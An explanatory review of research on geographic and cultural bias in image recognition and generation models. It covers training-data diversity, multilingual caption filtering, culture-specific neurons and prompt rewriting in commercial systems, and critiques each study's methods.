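Two results in the caption study make it doubtful that collecting more pictures of neglected countries would solve the problem.

The first concerns the training pictures themselves. The researchers measured how varied each country's pictures were with the Vendi score:

div = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

To calculate it, they used CLIP embeddings to compare every picture in a set with every other, then divided the resulting table of similarities by the number of pictures. The λs are the table's eigenvalues. If all the pictures are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the others are 0, and the score is 1. If the pictures have nothing in common, the score equals the number of pictures. A score of 9 therefore means the set is about as varied as nine completely different pictures.

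Countries with more pictures tended to have more varied ones, but the correlation was only moderate, averaging 0.54 in Re-LAION and 0.67 in DataComp1B. For houses it was weaker, at 0.28 and 0.37. For apartments it was 0.25 in one collection and 0.91 in the other, so the results for individual subjects may not be reliable. The researchers included a country only if it had more than 100 pictures of the subject, which leaves out the countries with the fewest. Going from 20 pictures to 200 might well add more variety than going from 2,000 to 20,000.

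The researchers use roads as an example. Norway had 715 pictures and a score of 8.8, while Mexico had 274 pictures and a score of 14.0. The Norwegian pictures mostly showed roads in mountain scenery. The Mexican ones also showed people and cars, and their captions often mentioned the police, the state or migrants. Mexico's higher score comes partly from news photographs that include a road. A model trained on them might learn more about police checkpoints than about Mexican streets, so variety isn't necessarily an advantage either.

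The researchers also compared real pictures from the training data with pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 1.3, which was trained on the English part of LAION. They used prompts such as "photo of a house in" followed by a country, and generated 250 pictures for each combination of subject and country. The real pictures were on average 2.7 times as varied as the generated ones, measured by the Vendi score.

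They also measured realism, the share of generated pictures that are close to real ones, and coverage, the share of real pictures that are close to generated ones. A model that draws the same convincing farmhouse 250 times would have high realism and low coverage. Stable Diffusion's realism was moderate to high, but its coverage was close to zero for countries on every continent.

The near-zero result probably makes the model look worse than it is. A real picture counts as covered only if it is nearer to some generated picture than that generated picture's close neighbours are. When the generated pictures are nearly alike, almost no real picture can be that near. The comparison is also uneven, because the prompts named only a subject and a country, while the real photographs show all sorts of settings. The researchers left out real pictures with captions longer than ten tokens (words or pieces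 of words) to reduce this mismatch, but acknowledge that it may still explain part of the gap. Using the real captions as prompts would have been fairer.

A lack of pictures can't fully explain the low coverage, since it also affects countries with plenty of them. The sample contained 30,818 kitchens from the United States and 144 from Morocco. The generated American kitchens looked almost identical, with a Vendi score of 1.67, compared with 2.52 for the Moroccan ones. Morocco's score was higher because the model, which had few examples, produced less consistent pictures, including outdoor "kitchens" and scenes with no kitchen at all.

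Cars in India are another example. The real pictures showed all kinds of cars, but the cars in the generated pictures tended to be old and battered. The researchers judged this by eye and found the problem much less noticeable for the United States. If they are right, the training images included a range of Indian cars and the model still produced the stereotype. Adding more pictures of modern Indian cars would help only if the model used them.

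Stable Diffusion 1.3 dates from 2022, but later models don't seem to have solved the problem. *GeoDiv* rates the variety of the main object on a scale from 0 to 1. Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 0.51, Stable Diffusion 3 scored 0.45, FLUX.1-dev scored 0.42 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 0.40. Stable Diffusion 3.5 also made 88% of British houses brick. Brick is common in Britain, so this is less wrong than the model's stone houses in Egypt, but it is little variety for one of the best-covered countries in the training collections.

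### Do rich countries have an advantage?

The number of pictures from a country correlated strongly with its GDP, at 0.82 on average across the three collections. This seems to contradict the 27-country survey, also led by Abhipsa Basu, which found no link between the ratings of default pictures and income per head.

Most of the conflict comes from using two different measures of income. The 0.82 correlation is with total GDP, and India has one of the world's largest economies but a low income per head. When the caption study used GDP per head, as the survey had, the correlation for Re-LAION was only 0.22. The researchers write that "wealthier countries tend to appear more frequently", but "countries with larger economies" would be more accurate. Houses are an exception, with a correlation of 0.28 with total GDP, perhaps because British property advertisements make up so much of the sample.

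The studies also measured different things, one by counting pictures in training data and the other by having people judge whether generated pictures resembled their surroundings. A country can supply many pictures and still have little influence on what a model draws when the prompt names no country. Japan and Germany both have very large economies, but their residents gave low ratings to pictures generated from such prompts.

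The choice of countries also matters. The caption study could count pictures from anywhere, but the survey included hardly any poor countries, so it could have missed a link with income.

The content of the pictures does reflect income. In *GeoDiv*, pictures of India, Nigeria and Colombia averaged 2.31 on a five-point scale of affluence, while those of Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom averaged 3.53. Some difference is realistic because these countries differ in wealth, but none of the models showed a balanced range of rich and poor scenes within a country.

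### From correlation to cause

A shortage of pictures plausibly causes models to draw a country badly, but these counts don't prove it. A large economy tends to have more websites, more professional photographers and more detailed advertisements, so its pictures may be not only more numerous but also better in quality and better captioned. Collecting thousands of poorly captioned snapshots would increase only the number of pictures. The caption study also doesn't report whether Stable Diffusion covered a country better when the training data had more pictures of it.

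Evidence on this question is mixed. In the study by Rege and colleagues described above, caption counts barely predicted the ratings of buildings. Girrbach and colleagues found a much stronger link for gender. How often women and men appeared in training pictures for a word such as "sailor" predicted about 60% to 70% of the differences in gender bias between words, both in CLIP and in two early versions of Stable Diffusion. Their results for race and ethnicity were inconclusive because too few of the pictures showed people who weren't white. They didn't test whether the country counts predict how models draw places, and even accurate prediction wouldn't prove causation.

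The most direct way to measure how the number of training pictures of a subject affects a model's output is to train the same model several times, varying that number. Verma and colleagues estimated that this would cost about $10 million for a single concept with 100,000 available images. They instead used one trained model and compared people and artists who appeared in its training data different numbers of times. To do this, they had to assume that pictures of different people are equally useful for learning, that every picture contributes the same amount, and that nothing else affects both the count and the result. These assumptions are reasonable for celebrity portraits but much less so for countries, because one country may be known for its mountain roads and another for its police checkpoints.

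## Training on images captioned in all languages

Many developers discard every picture whose caption isn't in English. *No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect by training otherwise identical models on different sets of pictures. These models recognise pictures rather than generate them, so the results apply only indirectly to image generators.

### Why developers keep only English captions

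*Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about a third of the captioned pictures in a raw web crawl have English captions. In popular training collections such as LAION-5B and DataComp, most pictures have English captions.

Some developers directly remove captions in languages other than English. OpenAI's CLIP and Google's similar model SigLIP both learned from English captions. The usual tests are in English, and multilingual models tend to do worse on them. Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *MetaCLIP 2* that the multilingual version of SigLIP scored 1.5 points lower than the English one on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. They add that developers had no public method for selecting good captions in other languages at the scale these models require.

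Other developers remove non-English captions indirectly, with a quality filter that keeps the picture-caption pairs with the highest CLIP scores. This removes captions that don't describe the picture, but a CLIP model trained on English may also give a low score to an accurate Turkish caption. One example from Nguyen and colleagues is the *yalı*, a traditional Turkish waterside house, which is missing from the top-scoring English data.

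*Who's in and who's out?* (2024) examined this kind of filter on DataComp. Captions in Western languages passed more often than others, and the filtered collection over-represented Western web domains and places. Among English captions alone, the gap between Western and non-Western countries was smaller but sometimes remained. The filter may therefore disadvantage a picture of Lagos even if its caption is in English.

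### Three versions of the same web data

Pouget and colleagues made three training sets from WebLI, Google's private collection of captioned web pictures. The English set contains only pictures with English captions. The worldwide set contains pictures with captions in all languages. The translated set has the same pictures as the worldwide set, but with all captions machine-translated into English, which helps to separate the effect of the pictures from that of the languages.

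They then trained SigLIP models on each set. SigLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and training makes this quantity small:

L = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(1 + exp(zᵢⱼ(−t xᵢ·yⱼ + b)))

Here N is the number of pairs in a batch, xᵢ is the embedding of picture i, yⱼ is the embedding of caption j, and t and b are numbers the model learns. If the caption belongs to the picture, z is 1 and training makes their embeddings more similar. Otherwise z is −1 and training makes them less similar. To recognise a picture, the model compares it with a list of English labels and chooses the label with the most similar embedding.

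The researchers trained each model on 10 billion image-caption pairs, and trained three models per dataset to measure how much the results vary by chance. Because the total was fixed, the worldwide models were trained on fewer English captions. The experiment therefore tests replacing some English data with non-English data rather than adding more.

Four of the tests use pictures from many countries. GLDv2 has 1,542 photographs of 884 landmarks in 84 countries. Dollar Street shows household objects in homes with different incomes, and GeoDE shows common objects in six world regions. For MaRVL, native speakers of Indonesian, Mandarin, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish chose the concepts and pictures. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For COCO, this is how often a model's first choice was correct when it matched a picture with its caption, or a caption with its picture.

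| Test | English | Worldwide | Translated | Translated minus English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLDv2 (landmarks) | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 | +5.6 |
| Dollar Street | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 | +1.4 |
| GeoDE | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 | +1.0 |
| MaRVL | 68.3 | 69.1 | 70.0 | +1.7 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 | −2.1 |
| COCO, picture to caption | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 | −5.3 |
| COCO, caption to picture | 42.9 | 38.1 | 37.8 | −5.1 |

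The largest gain was in recognizing landmarks. A model trained on English captions labelled the Milad Tower in Tehran as the CN Tower in Toronto, and São Paulo's cathedral as a basilica in Montreal. The worldwide model, trained on captions in all languages, labelled both correctly. The English-trained model's errors resemble those of image generators that put foreign architecture in pictures of non-Western places.

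More than half of the gain on landmarks appeared only after the captions were translated into English, although the pictures were the same. This is probably because the test uses English names, which a model can learn more easily from English captions. For household and common objects, the worldwide set with untranslated captions made almost no difference.

The effects varied by region and income. On Dollar Street, switching from the English to the translated set lowered accuracy for North America and Europe and raised it for regions such as South America and Africa. The English models recognised 29.9% of the objects in homes with a monthly income below $200, compared with 62.4% in the richest group. The translated set reduced this gap from 32.5 to 27.4 points. On MaRVL, results improved for Indonesian, Turkish and Mandarin concepts but hardly changed for Tamil and Swahili.

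Another test measured how much the image encoder had learned about places. The researchers took 25 GeoDE pictures per country and trained a simple classifier to guess the country from the embeddings. Its accuracy was 23.2% with the English-trained encoder and 37.1% with the one trained on worldwide data. Translation made no clear difference, as expected in a test without captions.

### How standard tests reward the filter

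Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research that found 53% of ImageNet's pictures came from the United States and Great Britain. COCO's pictures have a similar distribution. A developer who chooses the filter with the best ImageNet score will therefore tend to choose one that favours pictures from these countries. The score can't show that the model has become worse at recognising Iranian towers.

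A multilingual test doesn't necessarily solve this. Pouget and colleagues also used XM3600, which has pictures from 36 language regions, and found no significant difference between the three training sets when the captions were in English. Tourists seem to have taken most of its pictures from non-Western countries, and 12 of the 100 pictures from the Arab world show cars.

The researchers call for an end to training only on English captions, and suggest two ways to keep most of the performance on standard tests. A developer can train on worldwide data and then briefly fine-tune on English, or mix extra English data into the worldwide set from the start. These are some of their results, using the translated set:

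| Training | GLDv2 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 43.8 | 70.4 |
| Translated, then English for the last sixth | 45.9 | 70.3 |
| Equal mixture of both sets | 48.3 | 69.7 |
| One part English to five parts translated | 49.7 | 68.9 |
| Translated only | 49.5 | 68.2 |

Fine-tuning on English preserved the ImageNet score but lost over 60% of the landmark gain. The equal mixture kept about 80% of the gain and lowered the ImageNet score by 0.7 points, so it looks like the better choice for a developer who cares about places. However, fine-tuning takes much less compute if a worldwide model already exists. The order of training also matters, since models trained first on English and then on worldwide data had lower ImageNet scores for similar landmark scores. The researchers give no margins of error for the mixtures, so small differences may be due to chance.

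Nguyen and colleagues found no trade-off when they translated the captions of 128 million web pictures into English before applying a quality filter, so that the filter judged all the captions in the same language. ImageNet accuracy rose to 32.9%, from 31.6% when the original captions were filtered, and accuracy in GeoDE's weakest region rose from 68.8% to 70.9%. When the filtered sets were the same size, accuracy rose most for Africa, by 5.5 points.

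They also tested whether the translated wording caused the improvement. When they kept the pictures selected with the original captions and replaced only the captions with translations, both scores fell, so the benefit came from the different pictures that passed the filter. The results may differ from those of Pouget and colleagues because the collection was much smaller. The model saw each of the 16 million pairs in the best English-only set about eight times, and at that point new pictures from elsewhere may help more than further repetition.

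### Larger models and collections

Chuang and colleagues, mostly at Meta, repeated the comparison with a larger model and without translation. They first balanced the data in each language so that common subjects wouldn't crowd out rare ones. For English, they set a limit of about 170,000 captions per concept. If a concept appeared in 1.7 million captions, each of those captions had roughly a one-in-ten chance of selection. They kept every caption with a rare concept.

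| Training data | Pairs seen | GLDv2 | Dollar Street | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13 billion | 52.8 | 37.2 | 80.4 |
| Worldwide | 13 billion | 65.8 | 37.2 | 79.5 |
| Non-English only | 17 billion | 68.6 | 35.7 | 71.4 |
| Worldwide | 29 billion | 69.0 | 37.9 | 81.3 |

The landmark score rose by 13 points with the same number of pairs, more than twice the gain in *No Filter*. Even the model trained without English captions recognised far more landmarks by their English names than the English-trained model did. One possible reason is that many captions in other languages spell a landmark's name much as English does.

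The loss on ImageNet disappeared only when the model was trained on 29 billion image-caption pairs, enough to include as many English pairs as before. This took more than twice as much training. A smaller model still lost 0.7 points on ImageNet under the same conditions.

Results for household objects hardly improved in this study either. The gains on landmarks may mostly come from learning which name belongs to which building, and they don't show that a model has learned what a country's ordinary houses look like. None of these studies gives separate results for ordinary houses or streets.

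Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, tested whether an even larger collection helps. They trained models on collections of 1, 10 and 100 billion unfiltered image-text pairs in many languages. Each training run used 100 billion pairs in total, counting repeats, so it went through the smallest collection 100 times.

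Increasing the training data from 10 to 100 billion captioned images made no significant difference on the Western-centred tests but improved results on the culturally diverse ones. Most of the improvement was in guessing where a picture came from. The largest model's accuracy at this task on Dollar Street rose from 40.9% to 46.3%. Landmark recognition rose by 8.0 points from 1 to 10 billion images but only by 1.3 points from 10 to 100 billion, so collecting ten times more web data may do little to improve it further.

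The study also supports the suspicion about quality filters. Wang and colleagues compared two filtered collections of 5 billion pairs with a random English sample of the same size. One filter used CLIP, and the other used a classifier they had trained on web data in many languages. The CLIP filter did best on Western-centred tests, but both filtered collections did worse than the random sample on culturally diverse ones. Training the filter on multilingual data was evidently not enough to fix the problem.

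Removing filters can't make up for a scarcity of pictures on the web. Swahili made up only 0.046% of the 100 billion image-caption pairs, which may explain why results for Swahili concepts improved so little in *No Filter*. When Wang and colleagues raised the share of Swahili and six other languages rare in the data to 1% each, results improved for those languages and on the cultural tests but fell slightly for common languages.

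Google has partly followed this advice. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) used 90% English and 10% non-English data, citing *No Filter*. If about a third of WebLI is English, as in the 100-billion version, this is close to the most English-heavy mixture that Pouget and colleagues tested, which kept less than half of the landmark gain. SigLIP 2 was better than its predecessor at guessing where pictures came from, but showed little or no benefit in the breakdowns by income and region. Its training method also changed in many ways, so the improvement can't be credited to the data alone.

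### From recognising places to drawing them

Image generators use recognition models in two ways, one of which is as a text encoder. The first versions of Stable Diffusion used the text half of OpenAI's CLIP, and newer systems such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 combine CLIP encoders with a language model. If the encoder turns "Milad Tower" and "CN Tower" into nearly the same numbers, the rest of the system will have difficulty drawing two different towers. Training the encoder on worldwide data might separate them, but the generator would still need pictures of the Milad Tower to learn how it looks, and would need retraining to work with the new encoder. The gains in guessing a picture's country are less relevant here because they concern the image half of the model, which the text encoder doesn't include.

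Chuang and colleagues note that the makers of LAION, the dataset on which Stable Diffusion was trained, used OpenAI's CLIP to choose its pictures. A picture might also have been kept from the generator, then, because CLIP failed to match it with its caption. Even the non-English part of LAION-5B went through such a filter, and *Who's in and who's out?* found that it over-represents Western languages.

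Both routes make it plausible that worldwide data would improve generated pictures of places, but recognizing a place is easier than drawing it. A model can pick the Milad Tower from a list of 884 names by its outline alone, while a generator must draw the shaft, the windows and the surrounding city. A generator may also produce less variety than its training data contains, as Stable Diffusion did with American kitchens.

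Wang and colleagues include a test called "transfer to generative models", but it uses PaliGemma, which generates text about pictures rather than pictures. Even in this test, the larger collections did not consistently improve results.

To show that the gain extends to generated pictures of places, researchers would have to train at least two image generators that differ only in the geographic mix of their training pictures. The generators would need the same design, text encoder and amount of training, and preferably captions in one language. The researchers could then compare the generated houses, streets and landmarks with photographs, ask residents to rate them, and report the results by country. A separate experiment could change only the text encoder.

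There is no known published experiment of this kind. *GeoDiv* compares four finished generators, which differ in design and training as well as data, and Basu and colleagues compare one generator's pictures with real ones.

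## Cultural knowledge that a model has but does not use

More diverse training pictures help if a model hasn't learned what a Thai house looks like, but they may help much less if it has learned this and still draws something else. *On the Cultural Gap in Text-to-Image Generation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues) gives the usual explanation for poor pictures, that the cultural elements in the prompt are rare in the training set. *Where Culture Fades* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that the knowledge is there but ordinary prompts don't activate it strongly enough.

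### The same prompt with and without a culture

The researchers tested AltDiffusion and PEA-Diffusion, two diffusion models that accept prompts in many languages. They expected the prompt's language to indicate the culture, so that the Turkish words for "a traditional building" would produce a Turkish building.

To test this, they built CultureBench, a collection of 7,932 pictures from 15 language and region groups. They found the pictures through Google's image search, Wikipedia and similar sources, and experts removed those that seemed stereotyped. Each picture has two captions in the local language. The language model GPT-5 Nano wrote one with a "culture-style modifier", such as "Chinese-style", and a person wrote a "noun-only" one without it.

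The researchers generated pictures from both captions and scored them with an automatic test called CultureVQA. Two vision-language models (models that process both images and text), Qwen3-VL and Gemini 2.5 Flash, receive each picture without its prompt and label it as one of the 15 groups or "unrecognisable". A random guess would be right about 6% of the time. Naming the culture raised the share of correct labels from 23.1% to 44.4% for AltDiffusion and from 21.7% to 35.6% for PEA-Diffusion.

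### What the improvement proves

An improvement this large is good evidence that the models associate the names of cultures with recognisable visual features, but it doesn't prove that the features are accurate. A model that has learned only that Chinese roofs curve upwards could get many correct labels without being able to draw any real Chinese street.

Some of the improvement may also not come from unused knowledge, because the two captions often differ by more than the modifier. In examples from the published version, *Where Culture Fades* (2026), an Italian caption about pasta becomes one about noodles, and a Ukrainian bandura becomes a "traditional zither". These changes remove the object's name as well as the culture's. A caption about Chinese pavilions mentions "upturned eaves" in both versions, so even the noun-only caption describes a typical feature.

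A culturally neutral picture isn't necessarily a mistake either. Most Portuguese speakers live in Brazil, but the list of groups shown to human participants includes Portugal and not Brazil, so a good picture of a Brazilian house would count as an error. Nine of the 15 groups are European, one "Arab" group covers everything from Morocco to Iraq, and none covers South Asia, Latin America or sub-Saharan Africa.

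Even when the prompt named the culture, more than half the pictures got a wrong label or none. Missing knowledge may explain some of these failures, but many prompts describe things like metal boxes and milk jugs, which can look much the same in several countries. The researchers don't report how often CultureVQA labels real photographs correctly given the same 16 options, so it's unclear what score a perfect model would get.

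### Finding the parts that respond to culture

Shi and colleagues then looked for the place in the text encoder where a word like "Chinese" has its effect. A text encoder processes the prompt in a series of layers, and in each layer the words exchange information through attention. For each layer l, the researchers calculated

ΔCA(l) = (1/N) Σᵢ [CA(P_cult,i, l) − CA(P_noun,i, l)]

Here CA is the average attention from the modifier to the noun, P_cult and P_noun are the two versions of a prompt, and N is the number of pairs. The difference peaked at layer 16 in PEA-Diffusion and layer 14 in AltDiffusion. However, a noun-only prompt has no modifier, and the researchers don't explain what they measured instead. They also didn't check whether an ordinary adjective like "wooden" produces the same peak.

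Within that layer, they used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the layer's numbers as 4,096 entries, few of which are active at any time. They call these entries "neurons", although the entries aren't part of the original model. They scored each neuron by its average strength over all the samples, including those where it was inactive. They kept the neurons that scored high for prompts with a modifier and dropped those that were also strong for the noun alone. Each culture had only a few such neurons, and those of the six cultures shown didn't overlap.

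The researchers tested whether these neurons matter by switching them off while the prompt still named the culture. PEA-Diffusion's score fell from 35.6% to 7.7%, and AltDiffusion's from 44.5% to 12.0%. Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered the scores by only two or three points. But most neurons are inactive at any moment, and switching off an inactive one changes nothing, so this control is weaker than it looks. Both scores also fell far below those for noun-only prompts, so the intervention may have damaged the pictures in other ways.

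The most relevant experiment for buildings used the English prompt "a tall building". The researchers kept the same random starting point and activated the neurons for different cultures, including China and France, and the building's style changed each time. This is better evidence that the models contain the associations, because the prompt named no culture. But the researchers gave only a few examples and no measurements. Most tall buildings in China and France are modern towers that could stand in either country, so an obviously Chinese tower may be less realistic than the neutral one.

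*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 18 language models, which were tested on distinguishing the cultures that mythological figures come from. In 51% to 76% of cases, depending on the model, the distinction was present in the model's internal representations but missing from its answers. It was missing from both in only 10% to 33% of cases. This makes it plausible that image models also have knowledge they don't use, although a network can't always use the information that researchers can extract from it.

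### Two remedies

The first remedy works during generation and needs no further training of the image model. The system multiplies the strength Z of each neuron linked to the target culture:

Z′ = (1 + λ)Z

It then converts the list back into the layer's usual numbers and draws the picture as normal. Setting λ to 0 changes nothing. As λ rose, the score climbed to 35.9% at 7, then fell to 32.6% at 8. The paper gives λ for the main experiments as 6 in one passage and 7 in another.

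The second remedy is fine-tuning, but only at the layer that responds to culture. The researchers add a small module that adjusts the layer's output h:

h̃ = h + g(W₂ σ(W₁h))

W₁ and W₂ are small matrices that training adjusts, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and g keeps the numbers in a stable range. As with LoRA, the original weights don't change. Training took 2,000 steps on a single graphics card, with one picture per step. At each step, the system drew a picture from a noun-only caption, compared it pixel by pixel with the matching CultureBench photograph, and adjusted the module to reduce the difference. This comparison is a crude training signal for buildings, because two accurate pictures of the same pavilion from different angles differ in almost every pixel.

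These are the percentages of correct labels:

| | AltDiffusion | PEA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Noun-only prompt | 23.1 | 21.7 |
| Noun-only prompt, neurons amplified | 30.1 | 33.9 |
| Noun-only prompt, layer fine-tuned | 32.7 | 36.6 |
| Culture named in the prompt | 44.4 | 35.6 |

Both remedies clearly helped, while random versions of them changed the scores by less than three points, mostly downwards. But naming the culture in the prompt worked about as well for PEA-Diffusion and much better for AltDiffusion. The remedies are therefore mainly useful when the prompt doesn't name a culture and the system can infer the right one.

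The fine-tuning result is also weaker evidence for unused knowledge than the amplification result. The module learned from up to 2,000 new pictures, so some of its gain may come from information that wasn't already in the model.

Shi and colleagues also compared the improved PEA-Diffusion with other models on noun-only prompts. Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 25.1%, FLUX.1-dev 14.8% and Stable Diffusion XL 9.4%. These scores are weak evidence of cultural knowledge, because the prompts were in 15 languages and some of the models work mainly in English. Several of them failed to draw a wood carving at all when the prompt was in Chinese.

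On 100 new captions from outside CultureBench, amplification raised PEA-Diffusion's score from 15% to 22% and AltDiffusion's from 15% to 20%. With so few captions, these gains could be due to chance. Fine-tuning raised the scores to 35% and 32%, gains too large to be due to chance.

The researchers found no harmful side effects. For PEA-Diffusion, the CLIP score rose from 0.253 to about 0.29 with either remedy, and so did an automatic estimate of how much people would like the pictures. They write that the remedies preserve diversity, but none of their measures tests how much the pictures for one culture differ from each other. Amplification could make every Chinese building look alike without lowering any of the reported scores. They report no separate results for architecture, so it's unknown whether buildings improved as much as clothes and household objects.

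### Does the score reward stereotypes?

CultureVQA checks whether a picture can be matched with a culture, not whether it shows something real. A street crowded with red lanterns and curved roofs would be easy to label as Chinese, while an accurate picture of an ordinary apartment block in Chengdu might be labelled "unrecognisable" and count as a failure. The researchers describe stronger amplification as moving pictures towards the "prototypical features of the target culture", and the score rose as this happened. The score would also rise if the model were becoming more stereotyped.

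Their main check against human judgement doesn't answer this objection. Thirty experts and CultureVQA each picked the photograph that matched a given cultural element from sets of four real photographs. The experts were right 94.2% of the time and CultureVQA 91.6%. This shows that the vision-language models can recognise cultural features in real photographs, but none of those could show an invented street full of symbols. The task was also easier than the one in the main experiment, with four options instead of 16.

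A separate study with 50 experts did use generated pictures. In one task, the experts chose a culture from the same list of groups. In another, they rated how well a picture matched a named style, and the researchers' method scored 77.6, compared with 60.4 for the next best. People evidently noticed the change too, but they were also judging whether the picture looked typical of a culture, and objects such as lanterns can influence a person's judgment as easily as a model's.

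Other research suggests that obvious symbols do influence such models. *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists* (2025) added misleading geographic cues to pictures of cultural items. Every model became less accurate at identifying the items, and flags were especially distracting. *World in a Frame* (2025) added items from another country to pictures of food, and on average 15% of the models' answers switched to that country. For two versions of Qwen3-VL, the family that CultureVQA uses, the figures were 27% and 23%. Landmarks may be harder still, since *CultureVLM* (2025) found that vision-language models were generally weaker on history and landmarks than on other cultural subjects.

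How well a picture matches a country's name is also a poor guide to what people from that country think. Rege and colleagues measured how well generated pictures fitted a sentence that named only the country, such as "An image from China". They compared these scores with ratings by people of that nationality of how likely the object was to be found in their country. The correlations for three image models were only 0.20, 0.09 and 0.07.

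There is some evidence against this. Seo (2026), in *When the Judge Acts*, had versions of Qwen3-VL choose the best of three or four generated pictures for each of 300 prompts about ten countries, then looked up what share of people had flagged each picture as stereotyped. The share averaged 12.5% for random choices and 14.8% for the smaller model's choices, but the increase was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The larger model's increase over random choice was 1.6 points, which could also be chance.

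So a vision-language model doesn't have to favour stereotypes strongly. But Seo instructed the models not to reward cultural symbols for being numerous or recognisable. In CultureVQA, the only question is which culture a picture shows, and recognisable symbols are the easiest way to answer it.

A better score would subtract points for exaggeration. Malakouti and colleagues built one for pictures of social activities that rewards agreement with the prompt and penalizes exaggerated and invented details. Its correlation with human judgements was 27% higher than that of existing measures. For buildings, a simple first step would be to run CultureVQA on accurate photographs of plain streets and on exaggerated generated pictures, and compare how often it labels each correctly.

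### Telling unused knowledge from missing knowledge

Getting a model to use cultural knowledge it already has takes much less work than adding knowledge it lacks. Naming the place, having another model add the name to the prompt, or amplifying a few neurons can bring out unused knowledge. Missing knowledge requires new images, either as examples for fine-tuning or as references during generation.

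Earlier results suggest that models often fail to use what they know about national styles, and often lack knowledge of specific places. Ratings in the 27-country survey rose when the prompt named the country, so the models had learned something about national styles that their default pictures didn't show. For individual streets and little-known buildings, extra words in the prompt usually made little difference. The models probably lack that knowledge, so amplifying neurons for "Yemen" won't produce a particular street in Sanaa.

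Two projects on obscure subjects suggest how to test a single case. *Unify-Agent* (2026) compares four ways of getting the image model Bagel to draw little-known scenes, characters and objects: the prompt alone, with background information, with two reference pictures, and with both. *World-To-Image* (2025) describes a system that replaces obscure terms with familiar words and finds reference pictures on the web.

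A tester could check whether a model knows what the old tower houses of Sanaa look like. These are built of brick with white gypsum around the windows. The first prompts should give only names, from "a house" to "a house in Yemen" to "a tower house in the old city of Sanaa". If the white window frames appear without being mentioned in a prompt, the model has learned what these houses look like, and a more specific prompt is enough to produce them. The tester should generate many pictures for each prompt, using the same set of random seeds, and also try the Arabic name, because a failure may come from the spelling. As a control, the tester can swap in the name of another Yemeni town. If the pictures hardly change, the model is drawing a general Yemeni or Middle Eastern style.

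If the names don't work, the next prompt should describe the brick, the height and the white frames in ordinary words. If that works, the model can draw these features but hasn't connected them with Sanaa. A detailed prompt can then make up for the missing connection, at least for features that are easy to describe.

If the model draws Sanaa's houses correctly only when it is also given photographs, it probably lacks the visual knowledge, and a developer who wants it to draw them from the name alone will have to collect pictures for training. People who know Sanaa should compare all the generated pictures with photographs, without being told which prompt produced which. Labelling the pictures by country would not help, because a generic desert town with a few arches might be labelled "Arab" every time.

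## Prompt rewriting in commercial systems

Prompt rewriting can add local details that the user didn't ask for. For example, when researchers asked OpenAI's DALL·E 3 in Arabic for "a person doing sports in Egypt", the rewritten prompt described a runner on the bank of the Nile in Cairo, with the pyramids in the background.

The example comes from WORLDVIEW, a test collection by Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026). *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* uses it to audit the rewriting step in DALL·E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5. The researchers chose these systems because the systems' programming interfaces return the rewritten prompt. The websites don't show it, and users typically can't turn rewriting off. They had also planned to include xAI's system, but it stopped returning rewritten prompts shortly before they collected their data.

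### How far a place is from the default

The researchers wrote 280 short prompts such as "a living room", with 20 on each of 14 topics, including housing and public spaces. They submitted each prompt in English without a place, and then in 31 versions that added a place and were written in a language used there, such as Italian for "a living room in Italy". Some places appear in several languages, such as Switzerland in German, French and Italian. Each system therefore received 8,960 prompts (280 × 32).

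The first measure, the contextual markedness score, compares the rewritten prompt for a place with the rewritten prompt for the same subject without a place:

CMS = 1 − cos(e_default, e_place)

Here e is the embedding of the rewritten text. The United States had the lowest average in all three systems (0.21 to 0.31), followed by the United Kingdom (0.24 to 0.35). The highest average was 0.47, for Finland in Finnish with DALL·E 3. Places in the Middle East and North Africa also scored high.

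The low score means that prompts about the United States ended up most like prompts that named no country, which fits the American default that residents of other countries noticed in the pictures. It doesn't mean that the system added little, since Imagen 4 expanded even "a couple" into a man and a woman embracing on a beach at sunset and described their clothes.

The ranking also mixes the effects of place and language. The American and British prompts were in English, like the default ones, while most of the others went through machine translation at some point. The measure uses the whole text, including place names, so naming any place adds some distance. Some distance is desirable, because a Finnish street should look different from the default one.

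### Measuring flattening

The second measure, the cultural flattening score, concerns the words that rewriting adds. The researchers first removed place names and common words. They then gave each remaining word a weight, called TF-IDF, which is high if a system often adds the word for one combination of place and language but rarely for others. The score averages two shares:

CFS = (prevalence + spread) / 2

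Prevalence is the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive, meaning weighted above the system's 75th percentile. Spread is the share of prompts that received at least one of the ten most distinctive words. If 20% of the added vocabulary is distinctive and 90% of prompts received at least one of the top ten words, the score is (0.20 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.55.

Swiss and Nordic places scored highest, which is surprising in a study of bias against non-Western cultures. Finland in Swedish reached 0.55 with GPT-Image-1.5, and all three Swiss versions scored above 0.48 in every system. The United States, Germany and Romania averaged lowest. Arabic-speaking places were far from the default by the first measure, but some had only moderate flattening scores.

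The choice of formula may have affected this ranking. Urman and colleagues write that only high prevalence and high spread together indicate flattening, but their formula averages the two, so a place with 20% on one and 90% on the other scores 0.55, the same as a place with 55% on both. The average therefore doesn't penalise imbalance, although they write that it does. A geometric mean would, giving the first place √(0.20 × 0.90) = 0.42 and the second 0.55. The Swiss and Nordic places are very unbalanced, as only 15% to 22% of their added vocabulary was distinctive but the top ten words reached 77% to 96% of prompts.

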